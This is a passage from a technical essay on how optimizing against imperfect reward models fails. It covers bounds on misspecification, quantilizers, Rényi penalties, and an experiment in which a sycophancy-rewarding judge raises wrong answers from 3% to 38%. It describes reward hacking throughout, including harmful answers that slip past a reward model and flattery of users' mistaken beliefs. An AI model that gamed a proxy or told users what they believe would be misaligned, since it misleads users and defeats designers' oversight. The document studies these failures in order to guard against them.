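π_r(y) / π_h(y) = exp(β·d(y)) / E_{π_h}[exp(β·d)].

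The denominator is an average of values the numerator can take, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The ratio is therefore between exp(−βs) and exp(βs) for every response.

For example, a proxy that equals the true reward rounded to one decimal place has errors between −0.05 and 0.05, so s = 0.1. At β = 4, the factor exp(βs) is 1.49, so a harmful response with probability 0.1% under π_h has probability at most 0.15% under π_r. Because the bound is multiplicative, it limits the relative increase in the probability of rare events, which a total variation bound of 0.01 does not.

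A bound on the KL divergence takes one more step. Consider the blended rewards (1−t)·r + t·h, which run from the proxy at t = 0 to the true reward at t = 1. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, derive the identity

KL(π_r‖π_h) = β² ∫₀¹ (1−t) · Var_t(h − r) dt,

where Var_t is the variance under the distribution tilted by the blended reward. The proof tracks log Z along the path. Its slope is β times the average of h − r, and its curvature is β² times the variance. The KL divergence is the amount by which log Z at the end of the path exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the start, and Taylor's theorem turns that amount into the integral.

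A quantity that varies by at most s has a variance of at most s²/4 (Popoviciu's inequality), and the integral of 1−t from 0 to 1 is one half. Hence

KL(π_r‖π_h) ≤ β²s²/8.

For the rounded reward at β = 4, this is 0.02. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the distance is at most βs/4, or 0.1. If the sampler is also within δ of its target, the total shortfall in true reward is at most R·(δ + βs/4), which is 0.11 for δ = 0.01 and R = 1. This guarantee about the true reward depends on a fact about r and h that no sampler theorem supplies.

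A useful bound on s is hard to obtain. In the two-answer case s = 2, so at β = 4 the bound βs/4 equals 2, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. Knowing only that both rewards lie between 0 and 1 also gives s ≤ 2. A designer can know s when the error has a mechanical source such as rounding. For a learned reward model, s depends on the worst error over every possible response, and there are far too many responses to check.

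### Errors that are small only on average

Designers can estimate the average error on responses they sample, usually from the base model. A common measure is the mean squared error, E_p[(r − h)²], which weights each response by its probability under the base model. A large error on a rare response therefore has little effect on the average, but the tilt then multiplies that response's probability.

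Dandapanthula and colleagues study a general version of the two-answer case. The base model gives bad answers with probability ε, the proxy scores them γ above the good ones, and the true reward scores them 1 below. The proxy's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)², which is small when ε is small, but bad answers still become the majority once β exceeds log((1−ε)/ε)/γ.

That threshold depends on ε only through a logarithm. With ε = 3% and γ = 1, the mean squared error is 0.12 and the threshold is 3.48. If the flaw affects one answer in a million, the mean squared error falls to 0.000004, but the threshold rises only to 13.8. So making the flaw 30,000 times rarer allows a tilt only about four times as strong. If the proxy also overrates the rare answer more heavily, with γ = 5, the threshold drops to 2.8, while the mean squared error is only 0.000036. An audit of 10,000 responses from the base model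 would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one such answer.

Lukas (2025), summarizing joint work with Leon Lang and others, uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has low average error but the policy that optimizes it has high regret. *Regret* is how far a policy falls short of a comparison policy, here the best one available. In the summary's chatbot example, developers train a reward model to penalize harmful answers. People can write harmful answers in many styles, and the training data will contain almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model can give harmful answers in that style high scores while barely increasing its training error, and optimization can then lead the policy to produce them.

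The joint work also shows that if the training data give every possible response some probability, a small enough average error rules out high regret. But when the policy optimizes the reward without any penalty, the allowed error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and this condition is tight up to a factor of √2. There are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and nobody could train or test a reward model to that standard. Choosing the training data more cleverly may not help. If a hundred bad policies have no responses in common, at least one of them must rely on responses that make up 1% of the data or less. A reward model with an average error of 1% of the reward range could then favor that policy.

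The researchers prove that high regret remains possible under a KL penalty if, for every prompt, the base model gives some low-reward response a small enough probability. The two-answer arithmetic suggests why. At β = 1, a one-in-a-million answer needs a proxy lead of about 13.8 to become the majority, and an error that large adds only about 0.0002 to the mean squared error. As the answer's base probability ε falls, the lead it needs grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to ε.

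These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can have low average error, not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas makes this point and adds that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. How often the bad case occurs in practice is an empirical question. But the worst case determines what a guarantee certifies, because a theorem that assumes only low average error about the reward has to hold for the cat-emoji reward model as well.

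### What coverage costs

How much regret must a given average error allow? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this for every possible algorithm that can draw responses from the base model and see their probabilities and proxy rewards, but never the true reward. They compare the algorithm with a better policy π* and measure coverage by the coefficient

C = Σ π*(y) · ( π*(y) / p(y) ).

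A large C means poor coverage. If π* produces only outputs that the base model generates a sixteenth of the time in total, and keeps their relative probabilities, C is 16.

Their lower bound holds for any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows. Whatever the algorithm, there is some true reward, some proxy with the stated mean squared error and some policy π* with a coefficient of at most C such that

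regret ≥ ¼ · √( C × mean squared error ).

With a mean squared error of 0.01, the regret is at least ¼ · √0.16 = 0.1 when C = 16 and at least 0.5 when C = 400, where the maximum reward may be as low as 1.

A simple construction shows where such a bound comes from. The base model's output is divided into 16 equally likely groups. The proxy gives every response the same score. The true reward agrees with it except in one group, where every response is worth 0.4 more. The mean squared error is 0.4²/16 = 0.01, whichever group has the higher reward. Since the proxy doesn't indicate which group that is, any algorithm must give at least one group a probability of 1/16 or less. If that group has the higher reward, the regret is at least 0.4 × 15/16 = 0.375. Tilting by a constant leaves the base model unchanged, so sampling from the target is trivial. An exact sampler has a total variation distance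 of zero from the target and a regret of 0.375.

The same quantities also limit the damage from above. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under any policy is at most √(C × mean squared error), where C is now that policy's own coefficient. Best-of-n can return a response with at most n times its base probability, so its coefficient is at most n. Huang and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

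C·log(1/ε_r)/n + √( n × mean squared error ),

for rewards between 0 and 1, where C belongs to π* and ε_r is the root mean squared error. The first part falls as more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second part grows because more draws also reach further into responses that the proxy overrates. They show that this growth is no artifact of the proof: for any n above a constant, there are cases where the regret really is about √(n × mean squared error), up to logarithmic factors. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can fall short of the best rate that any algorithm could achieve, unless coverage is good for every single response rather than on average.

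For an exact tilted sampler, β plays the role of n. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies any response's probability by at most e^β. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the average error under π_r is at most 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.74 at β = 4. Huang and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that the tilted distribution can miss the best achievable rate whatever the value of β. A different penalty, which implements pessimism about uncertain rewards, attains it.

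Their experiments found the predicted decline on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was used to choose the answers. Several base models became more accurate as n grew, then less accurate. For Phi-3-Mini, the best of 8,192 draws was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw from the base model. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the same number of draws gave a 13.1% improvement. The theory predicts that the harm from large n depends on the reward model's error. A user who sees only the proxy reward cannot tell whether accuracy is improving or declining, because the proxy reward keeps rising in both cases.

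### Measuring the error where optimization leads

The integral for KL(π_r‖π_h) contains variances under distributions between π_r and π_h, so errors matter where optimization leads and not only where the base model usually goes. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this to analyze designers who can afford expert scores for a limited number of responses. The designers draw those responses from a distribution ρ of their choice, use the scores to correct the proxy, and then optimize the corrected proxy r. Let J(q) be the average true reward under q minus (1/β)·KL(q‖p). The theorem is

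J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) · K · Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures how much error remains on responses drawn from ρ. The coverage factor K is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under any distribution on the path from π_r to π_h and its probability under ρ. The proof replaces each variance in the integral with K times the variance under ρ.

The regret in this theorem is a loss in J, which includes the penalty for diverging from the base model. In the two-answer case at β = 4, the regret is 1.01, of which 0.63 is lost true reward and 0.38 is extra divergence. If ρ is the base model, the variance is 0.116, but K is 20.9 because the bad answer's probability can rise from 3% to 62.8%. The bound is then 4.87, nearly five times the actual regret. For the one-in-a-million flaw with γ = 1 at β = 20, the variance is 0.000004 and K is about a million. Their product is about 4, which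 is larger than in the two-answer case. A low average error therefore doesn't ensure a small bound, because K can be large.

It assumes that ρ gives some probability to everything the base model can produce and that training is an exact tilt. A total variation guarantee for the sampler does not justify the second assumption, because J depends on KL divergence. For example, a sampler within 0.01 of its target could put 1% of its probability on a response that has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under π_h, and this response alone would contribute about 2.3 to the divergence.

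The larger difficulty is that K depends on h, which is unknown. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie within a set distance of the original proxy, though they acknowledge that designers typically can't verify this. Under that assumption, they derive the distribution ρ with the smallest worst-case K. This *envelope distribution* gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability it could have after tilting by any allowed reward. Sampling from it shows the expert more of the responses that are rare now but could become common after optimization. In a stylized case with many distinct bad answers of total probability ε, finding them all takes on the order of 1/ε times as many labels with samples from the base model as with samples from the envelope, or about 33 times as many at ε = 3%.

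### Heavy-tailed errors

A finite bound on the error of every response rules out the most extreme case. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study KL penalties when the proxy reward is the true reward plus a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that in this setting some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

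The construction gives a total probability of c/t to responses with a proxy reward above t, and leaves the relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Those responses contribute at least c to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r > t) ).

Suppose a policy gives probability 10/t to responses whose proxy reward r exceeds t, so that they contribute at least 10 to its expected proxy reward. If P(r > t) = 1/t³ under the base model, the policy gives these responses 1% of the probability at t = 1,000, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them 0.001%, and the divergence is 0.0003. With an exponential tail, P(r > t) = e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases. A heavy tail therefore lets a policy gain the same proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by exploiting larger errors less often.

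If the true reward has a light tail, its average stays close to the base model's when the KL divergence is close to zero. The policy therefore gains unlimited proxy reward but almost no true reward, which is the failure named in the paper's title. This result holds even if the error is not independent of the true reward.

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the average of exp(β·r) under the base model is infinite for every positive β. Z is then infinite, so the tilted distribution does not exist and a guarantee about sampling from it cannot apply. Real language models produce responses of limited length, so their rewards are bounded and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues call such rewards "heavy-tailed" in practice if they reach very large values and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that occurs. In that case, a few extreme responses could dominate Z.

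The theorem establishes that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training might find others. A bounded reward prevents this effect but not ordinary over-optimization, which occurs with the two-answer proxy even though its only values are 0 and 1. Capping a reward can also create a new error. In their example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading system no incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

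### Errors unrelated to the true reward

Light-tailed errors can do little harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The form of the tilt makes this plausible. Let r = h + x, where h is the true reward and x is the error, so that exp(β·r) = exp(β·h) · exp(β·x). When h and x are independent under the base model, the second factor has the same average at every level of h, so it cancels. The true reward then has the same distribution under π_r as under π_h, and the misspecification term is zero, however large the typical error is. However, the error increases the divergence from the base model. If h and x both follow a standard normal distribution, the KL divergence is β² instead of β²/2.

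Independence between the error and the true reward matters most here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of the true reward, yet selecting for higher proxy scores eventually stops raising the average true reward. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 inside it. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. They state that the average true reward tends to 0 as the selected score increases. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because a large error produces the highest score when the true reward is at the top of that range.

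Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, identifies the part of the tilt that causes such trouble. He writes the proxy as α times true quality plus (1−α) times a spurious feature, such as a style that raters liked. The tilt then multiplies the probability of each quality level by exp(αβ × quality) and by the average of exp((1−α)β × feature) among responses of that quality. If the feature is equally common at all quality levels, the second factor cancels and only a weaker tilt remains.

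Suppose instead that α is 0.8 and that half of the base model's responses are good (quality 1) and half are poor (quality 0). The feature is 10 for 1% of the poor responses and 0 for all other responses. The share of good responses rises from 50% to 76% at β = 2, then falls to 44% at β = 4 and 7% at β = 6. The proxy puts 80% of its weight on true quality, but the average of an exponential depends mostly on its largest values, so the few poor responses with the feature make up most of the samples when β is high.

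Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme Starling scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained roughly 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13, whereas a heavy tail allows reward to rise with little divergence.

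This evidence comes from only two fairly small reward models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. If the finding holds more widely, heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimization, which earlier experiments documented in learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think it is likelier that the errors depend on the true reward, since optimizing for a high error may activate features of the reward model associated with responses people dislike.

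## Guarantees that hold even when the reward is wrong

A proof that a sampler follows its target can support a limited safety claim even when the proxy reward is badly wrong. Suppose every proxy reward lies between 0 and R, and let B be any set of responses that people would consider harmful. Tilting multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(β·r(y))/Z. The numerator is at most exp(βR), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1. Hence

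π(B) ≤ exp(βR) · p(B).

If the sampler's output distribution q is within total variation distance δ of the target, then

q(B) ≤ exp(βR) · p(B) + δ.

This derivation doesn't use the true reward, so the bound holds for the backwards proxy as well as for a perfect one. Its usefulness depends on how often the base model produces the harm. For R = 1 and β = 4, the factor exp(βR) is 54.6. If the base model produces a harm once in a million responses, the target gives it a probability of at most 55 in a million. At a base rate of 3%, the bound is 164%, which rules out nothing.

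Tilting multiplies the odds of B by at most exp(βR), which gives a slightly tighter bound. For the harm with a 3% base rate, the bound is 62.8%, exactly the rate of bad answers in the two-answer case. No tighter bound is therefore possible from the reward range and the base rate alone.

### Sampling error and rare harms

A sampling error of δ = 0.01 adds 10,000 in a million to the 55 in a million from tilting. This raises the bound to just over 1%, nearly all of it from the sampler. For the bound to put a useful limit on the rare harm, δ would have to be closer to 0.00001.

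How much more computation that extra accuracy takes depends on the algorithm. The number of steps in the backtracking theorem grows with log(1/δ), so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.00001 takes about 2.5 times as many steps. In the particle filtering bound of Golowich, Chen and colleagues, the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of particles, so the same improvement takes a million times as many particles.

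Some samplers avoid the additive term. If an algorithm returns one of n independent draws from the base model, its output can be harmful only if at least one draw is harmful, so the probability of harm is at most n·p(B). With 20 draws, best-of-n and soft best-of-n therefore produce the one-in-a-million harm with probability at most 20 in a million, whatever the reward and however far the output is from the target.

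QAlign has a similar property if its first response is drawn from the base model. At the start, no response has more than Z times its target probability, and a step that leaves the target distribution unchanged cannot increase this largest ratio. After any number of steps, the current response is therefore y with probability at most Z·π(y) = p(y)·exp(β·r(y)), so the first bound above holds without a correction for sampling error. This follows from the balance condition behind QAlign's convergence theorem, although the theorem itself gives no error bound after 1,000 steps. The bound applies to the chain's current response, not to a majority vote over the chain.

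### Quantilizers

An older proposal limits the same ratio directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced *quantilizers* in a paper summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by proxy reward. With q = 0.1, it discards the lowest-scoring 90% of the probability mass and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

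No response can then have more than 1/q times its base probability. Multiplying this bound by any nonnegative cost function and summing over responses shows that the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's, even if nobody knows the cost function. The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the base model's for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best strategies with this property. A limit that holds for every cost function must hold for one that assigns a cost to only one response, so no response's probability can exceed 1/q times its base probability. A strategy maximizes proxy reward under that cap by giving the highest-scoring responses the maximum allowed probability and the others none.

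In the three-answer case, quantilizers perform as follows.

| q | Exploiting answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 3% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

A tilt with exp(βR) also equal to 2 reaches an average true reward of only 0.49. The 0.5-quantilizer does better because it drops the dull answers completely, but quantilizers with smaller q over-optimize just as a strong tilt does.

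A limit on cost becomes a guarantee about the true reward only with a further premise. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown remainder. Suppose the remainder averages at least −k on the base distribution and is never above c, so that the proxy never underrates a response by more than c. Then the average true reward of a q-quantilizer is at least

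average proxy reward − k/q − c·(1−q)/q.

In the three-answer case, the proxy reward is 3 too high for the exploiting answer and correct for the others, so k = 0.09 and c = 0. A designer who knew these two numbers, but not which answers were exploits, could compute the lower bound for each q. It equals the true average in every row of the table, so the designer would correctly choose q = 0.5. For the backwards proxy in the two-answer case, k = 0.06 and the lower bound is −0.03/q for every q of at least 0.03. This bound is highest at q = 1, so the designer would leave the base model unchanged.

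The guarantee is sensitive to c. In the three-answer case, if the designer can't rule out that the proxy underrates some responses by 0.44 or more, the best lower bound is again at q = 1. This is because large hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset large hidden losses, and a quantilizer might keep the losses while discarding the benefits. Carey proves that if the remainder has no upper or lower limit, copying the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or plain optimization, depending on k and the size of the possible loss.

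Training a network to act as a quantilizer adds another source of error, because the network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, so the cap of 1/q does not necessarily hold. Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, using a limited number of demonstrations (380 in pinball). In the pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the imagined designer does not want. Quantilizers achieved higher true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the theorem's premise.

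The cap also weakens over repeated decisions, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately at q = 1/8, each choice is at most 8 times as likely as before, but a particular pair of choices can be 64 times as likely. Similarly, with a tilt at β = 4 and R = 1, a harm that takes two separately tilted responses can become e⁸ (about 2,981) times as likely. A guarantee for a conversation or a long task therefore has to limit how much more likely the whole sequence can become.

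### Pessimism about high scores

The factor exp(βR) is so large because exponential tilting rewards high scores so strongly. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large ratios q(y)/p(y) more heavily. With the penalty

(1/2β) · Σ p(y) · ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 )²,

the best distribution is

p(y) · max( β·(r(y) − λ), 0 ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. (They use β for the inverse.) Probability now grows in proportion to the reward above λ, and responses that score below λ disappear. For rewards between 0 and R, no response can have more than βR + 1 times its base probability. At β = 4 and R = 1 this factor is 5, compared with 54.6 for the exponential tilt.

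The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm draws N responses from the base model and finds the λ for which the sampled weights average 1. It then applies rejection sampling with these weights and, if it rejects all N candidates, returns one more draw from the base model.

With the backwards proxy at β = 4, the target gives 14.6% bad answers, compared with 62.8% for the exponential tilt. The penalty raises the β at which bad answers become the majority from 3.48 to about 16, but a large enough β still produces a bad majority.

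Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee about the true reward. For a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C × mean squared error) + C/β + β × mean squared error,

once N exceeds roughly βR times a logarithmic factor. The second term falls as β grows, because a weak tilt gives up reward that a better policy would earn. The third grows because a strong tilt relies more on the proxy's errors. The sum is smallest, up to constants, when β = √(C / mean squared error), and it then matches the coverage lower bound on what any algorithm can achieve. For C = 16 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, this gives β = 400, and each of the three terms is 0.04.

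For any fixed β, the bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra computation can't push performance below it. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. Performance may still decline as N grows if the algorithm starts above the bound.

A small regret bound doesn't ensure an improvement over the base model. In the two-answer case, suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the proxy is shifted so that it scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones a 2. The mean squared error is then 0.12, and a policy that always gives the good answer has C = 1.03. At the recommended β of about 2.9, 11.5% of answers are bad, compared with only 3% from the base model. The regret of 0.115 is still well within √(C × mean squared error), which is 0.35. The exponential tilt at the same β would give 36.7% bad answers.

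### Penalties between KL and a hard cap

The KL and chi-squared penalties and the hard cap of a quantilizer are closely related. For α > 1, the *Rényi divergence* of order α is

D_α(q‖p) = 1/(α−1) · log Σ q(y) · ( q(y)/p(y) )^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio q(y)/p(y) as α grows without limit. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of q's coverage coefficient. The order determines how tightly a given divergence limits the probability of rare harms. The table shows the highest probability that any distribution can give to a harm while its divergence from the base model is at most 1.

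| Divergence limited to 1 | Harm with base probability of one in a million | Harm with base probability of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 9.5% | 47.8% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.13% | 25.4% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.00027% | 8.2% |

Whatever the reward, the probability of a harm can rise from one in a million to one in eleven under a KL limit of 1, but only to 2.7 in a million under the same limit on infinite-order Rényi divergence.

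*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi penalties as a remedy for catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gains unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. In the earlier example where P(r > t) = 1/t³, raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 shrinks the KL divergence almost to zero but increases the order-2 Rényi divergence from 11.5 to 18.4, so a limit on the Rényi divergence blocks the strategy.

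They show that the best policy under a Rényi limit gives each response a probability proportional to

p(y) · max( r(y) − t, 0 )^(1/(α−1))

for some threshold t, unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses. At α = 2 this has the same form as the chi-squared target. Their main guarantee limits how far the average reward can rise above the base model's when the Rényi divergence is bounded. It assumes that under the base model, the probability of a reward more than x from its average falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a factor of 2, for some positive K and θ. A value of θ = 2 corresponds to tails like those of a normal distribution, and smaller values allow heavier tails.

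The example with 1/t³ fails this assumption for every θ, because a power of t eventually exceeds any such exponential. For order 2, however, a finite variance is enough. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can then change by at most the quantity's standard deviation under the base model times √(exp(D₂) − 1). With a divergence of 1, the limit is 1.31 standard deviations.

The bound limits only the reward it is applied to. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their theorem prevents catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model", but limiting the proxy's rise does not keep the true reward from falling. With the backwards proxy and an order-2 limit of 1, the average proxy reward rises only from 0.03 to 0.254, but it rises because bad answers increase from 3% to 25.4%. Applying the same inequality to the true reward does limit the harm, and in this case it gives a limit of exactly 25.4% bad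 answers. The assumption about variance or tails must then hold for the true reward, which nobody observes.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to powers as high as 10 to create heavy tails. They used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true reward. Under the KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and leveled off. They used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases. The higher-order runs therefore had a heavier penalty for the same change in the policy, which may account for part of the difference.

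### Staying close to a model presumed safe

All these bounds transfer safety from the base model, so a designer may choose a base model for its safety and get usefulness from elsewhere. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does this for copyright. It uses a "safe" model that was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a "risky" model that is more capable but may have memorized protected books.

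For each token, the algorithm looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. The solution is proportional to

safe^w · risky^(1−w),

where each factor is that model's probability for the token. The algorithm finds the smallest weight w that satisfies the budget. This is an exponential tilt of the safe model, with the logarithm of risky/safe as the reward and 1−w as the tilt strength.

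The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If the budget is k per token and the maximum length is T, the total divergence from the safe model is at most K = kT. The algorithm stays within this limit while saving unused budget for later tokens and starting with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized. It judges memorization by the five prompt tokens that are most likely under the risky model relative to the safe one.

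What this guarantee rules out depends on the budget. He et al. tested k from 0.1 to 20 with up to 200 tokens, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000. Suppose a protected passage is 50 tokens long and the safe model gives each token a probability of 5%. The whole passage has a probability of about e^(−150). At k = 1, the divergence over the first 50 tokens is at most 50, and the KL guarantee rules out only verbatim copying rates above about 34%. He et al. also prove a version for the infinite-order Rényi divergence, which limits the rate to e^(−100) at the same budget. At k = 3, neither version rules out anything for this passage.

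In tests on excerpts from 16 novels, with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and Llama 3.1 70B as the risky one, some settings reduced measured copying by at least 75% of the gap between the two models. At such settings, evidence supported up to 53% of the claims in generated biographies, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. "Safe" has a narrow meaning here, since staying close to a model with so few supported claims offers no protection against false statements.

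### How far the premises can be tested

Designers control some of the numbers in these guarantees. They can clip a reward to a known range, fix β or q, and compute a divergence at every token. Ordinary software tests can check whether the code respects those limits. None of these numbers measures harm, so every conclusion about behavior needs a separate premise about harm.

For the bound on bad events, that premise is the base rate p(B). If n independent samples contain no harmful response, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so establishing a rate under one in a million takes about three million clean samples and a reliable way to recognize harm. Suppose a designer wants to show that a system with β = 4 and R = 1 causes harm less than once in a thousand responses. To use the bound, the designer must establish a base rate below 18 in a million, which takes about 164,000 clean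 samples. Testing the finished system directly takes only about 3,000, but the result from the bound has the advantage that it still holds after the designer replaces the reward model with another that has the same range.

A harm's base rate also depends on the prompt. If a user finds a prompt that raises it from one in a million to 3%, the bound is no longer useful, and a test on typical prompts would not measure that higher rate.

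Average errors are easier to check under a chi-squared penalty than under an exponential tilt. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and experts find no errors in 10,000 responses from the base model, undetected errors can add at most about 0.0003 to the mean squared error, with 95% confidence. For C = 16, this adds at most 0.07 to √(C × mean squared error). Coverage is harder to establish because C depends on a better policy that nobody has yet. On math problems with known answers, a designer can estimate C from the share of correct responses, but open-ended advice has no similar count. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best β depends on quantities that may be unknown.

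The quantilizer guarantee depends on an average, k, and a worst-case limit, c. Experts can estimate k from a sample if no single loss is enormous, but no sample can establish c, because it must hold for every response. The essay *when to use quantilization* concludes that for a fully general, autonomous task, hidden effects may be unlimited in both directions, so only imitation has a guarantee. For narrower tasks, the essay's conditions are that people express everything important in either the reward or the demonstrations, and that doing slightly better than a person is enough. It leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

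Samples give limited evidence about tails, because events much rarer than one in n seldom appear in n draws. Zhang and colleagues compare reward scores with a normal distribution and report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. A clipped proxy automatically meets their tail assumption, but clipping doesn't change the true reward, so the designer still has to argue that the worst outcomes are limited in severity or sufficiently rare.

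Anchored Decoding assumes that its safe model is copyright-free. This premise is easier to investigate than most, because auditors can inspect the model's training data and its licenses. Some documents might still be mislabeled, and the guarantee would allow the system to reproduce them. Anchored Decoding says that the guarantee's practical meaning depends on the safe model being "a genuinely copyright-free reference", and that the guarantee is not a legal certification. A bound on divergence cannot settle the legal question of whether a particular output infringes a copyright.

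## Experiments that separate sampling error from reward error

When a system's performance changes, three things have often changed together: how closely the output follows the target distribution, how heavily the target weights the reward, and the reward itself. An experiment can separate their effects only by changing one at a time. The simplest way to eliminate sampling error is to restrict the model to a few possible answers, so that a program can compute every probability in the tilted distribution and sample from it exactly.

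### A judge that rewards agreement

Dandapanthula and colleagues separated sampling error from reward error in an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe. They used quiz questions from TriviaQA, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had a simulated user tentatively express belief in the wrong one. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, had to choose between the two. Its prompt contained a short factual passage and an instruction to ignore the user's belief, so it chose wrongly only 3.1% of the time. The same model also served as the judge, with instructions to rate a response +1 for reinforcing the user's belief, 0 for answering neutrally or correcting the user politely, and −1 for hostility. The true reward was 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one.

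An exact tilt toward this judge at β = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The table shows results for other tilt strengths and for a smaller judge with 9 billion parameters. The last column applies the odds formula from the two-answer case, assuming the judge scores the wrong answer 0.75 above the correct one on every question.

| β | Errors, 27B judge | Errors, 9B judge | Formula with a lead of 0.75 |
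|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The formula comes close to the 27B judge's results, although those average over 58 questions on which the judge's lead varied. So the rise in errors can be calculated once the lead is known. The experiment adds a measurement of the lead that a real language model produced as a judge.

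The harm from this reward error depended on the conversation. When the user denied the correct answer instead of proposing a wrong one, the exact tilt toward the same 27B judge gave 3.4% errors, compared with 4.3% for the model alone. A designer who tested the judge only on conversations of that kind would have missed the reward error. The researchers planted the error, so the experiment doesn't show how often judges have such errors.

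### Correcting the reward while sampling stays exact

Dandapanthula and colleagues then used a limited number of correct labels, each replacing the judge's score for one answer with the true reward. They recomputed the exact tilt at β = 4 each time, so any improvement came from the reward and not from sampling. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate fell only from 37.7% to 33.5%. About 97% of those draws were correct answers, so few labels went to the wrong answers that the judge overrated. With 256 labels on answers from the envelope distribution, the error rate fell to 2.1%, below the base model's 3.1%. Labeling all 116 answers lowered it to 0.06%.

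The envelope distribution, as described earlier, favors responses that could become common after optimization. To compute it, a designer first tilts the base model by the uncorrected judge. A response with probability s under that tilted model then gets the weight

s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−β·σ) ).

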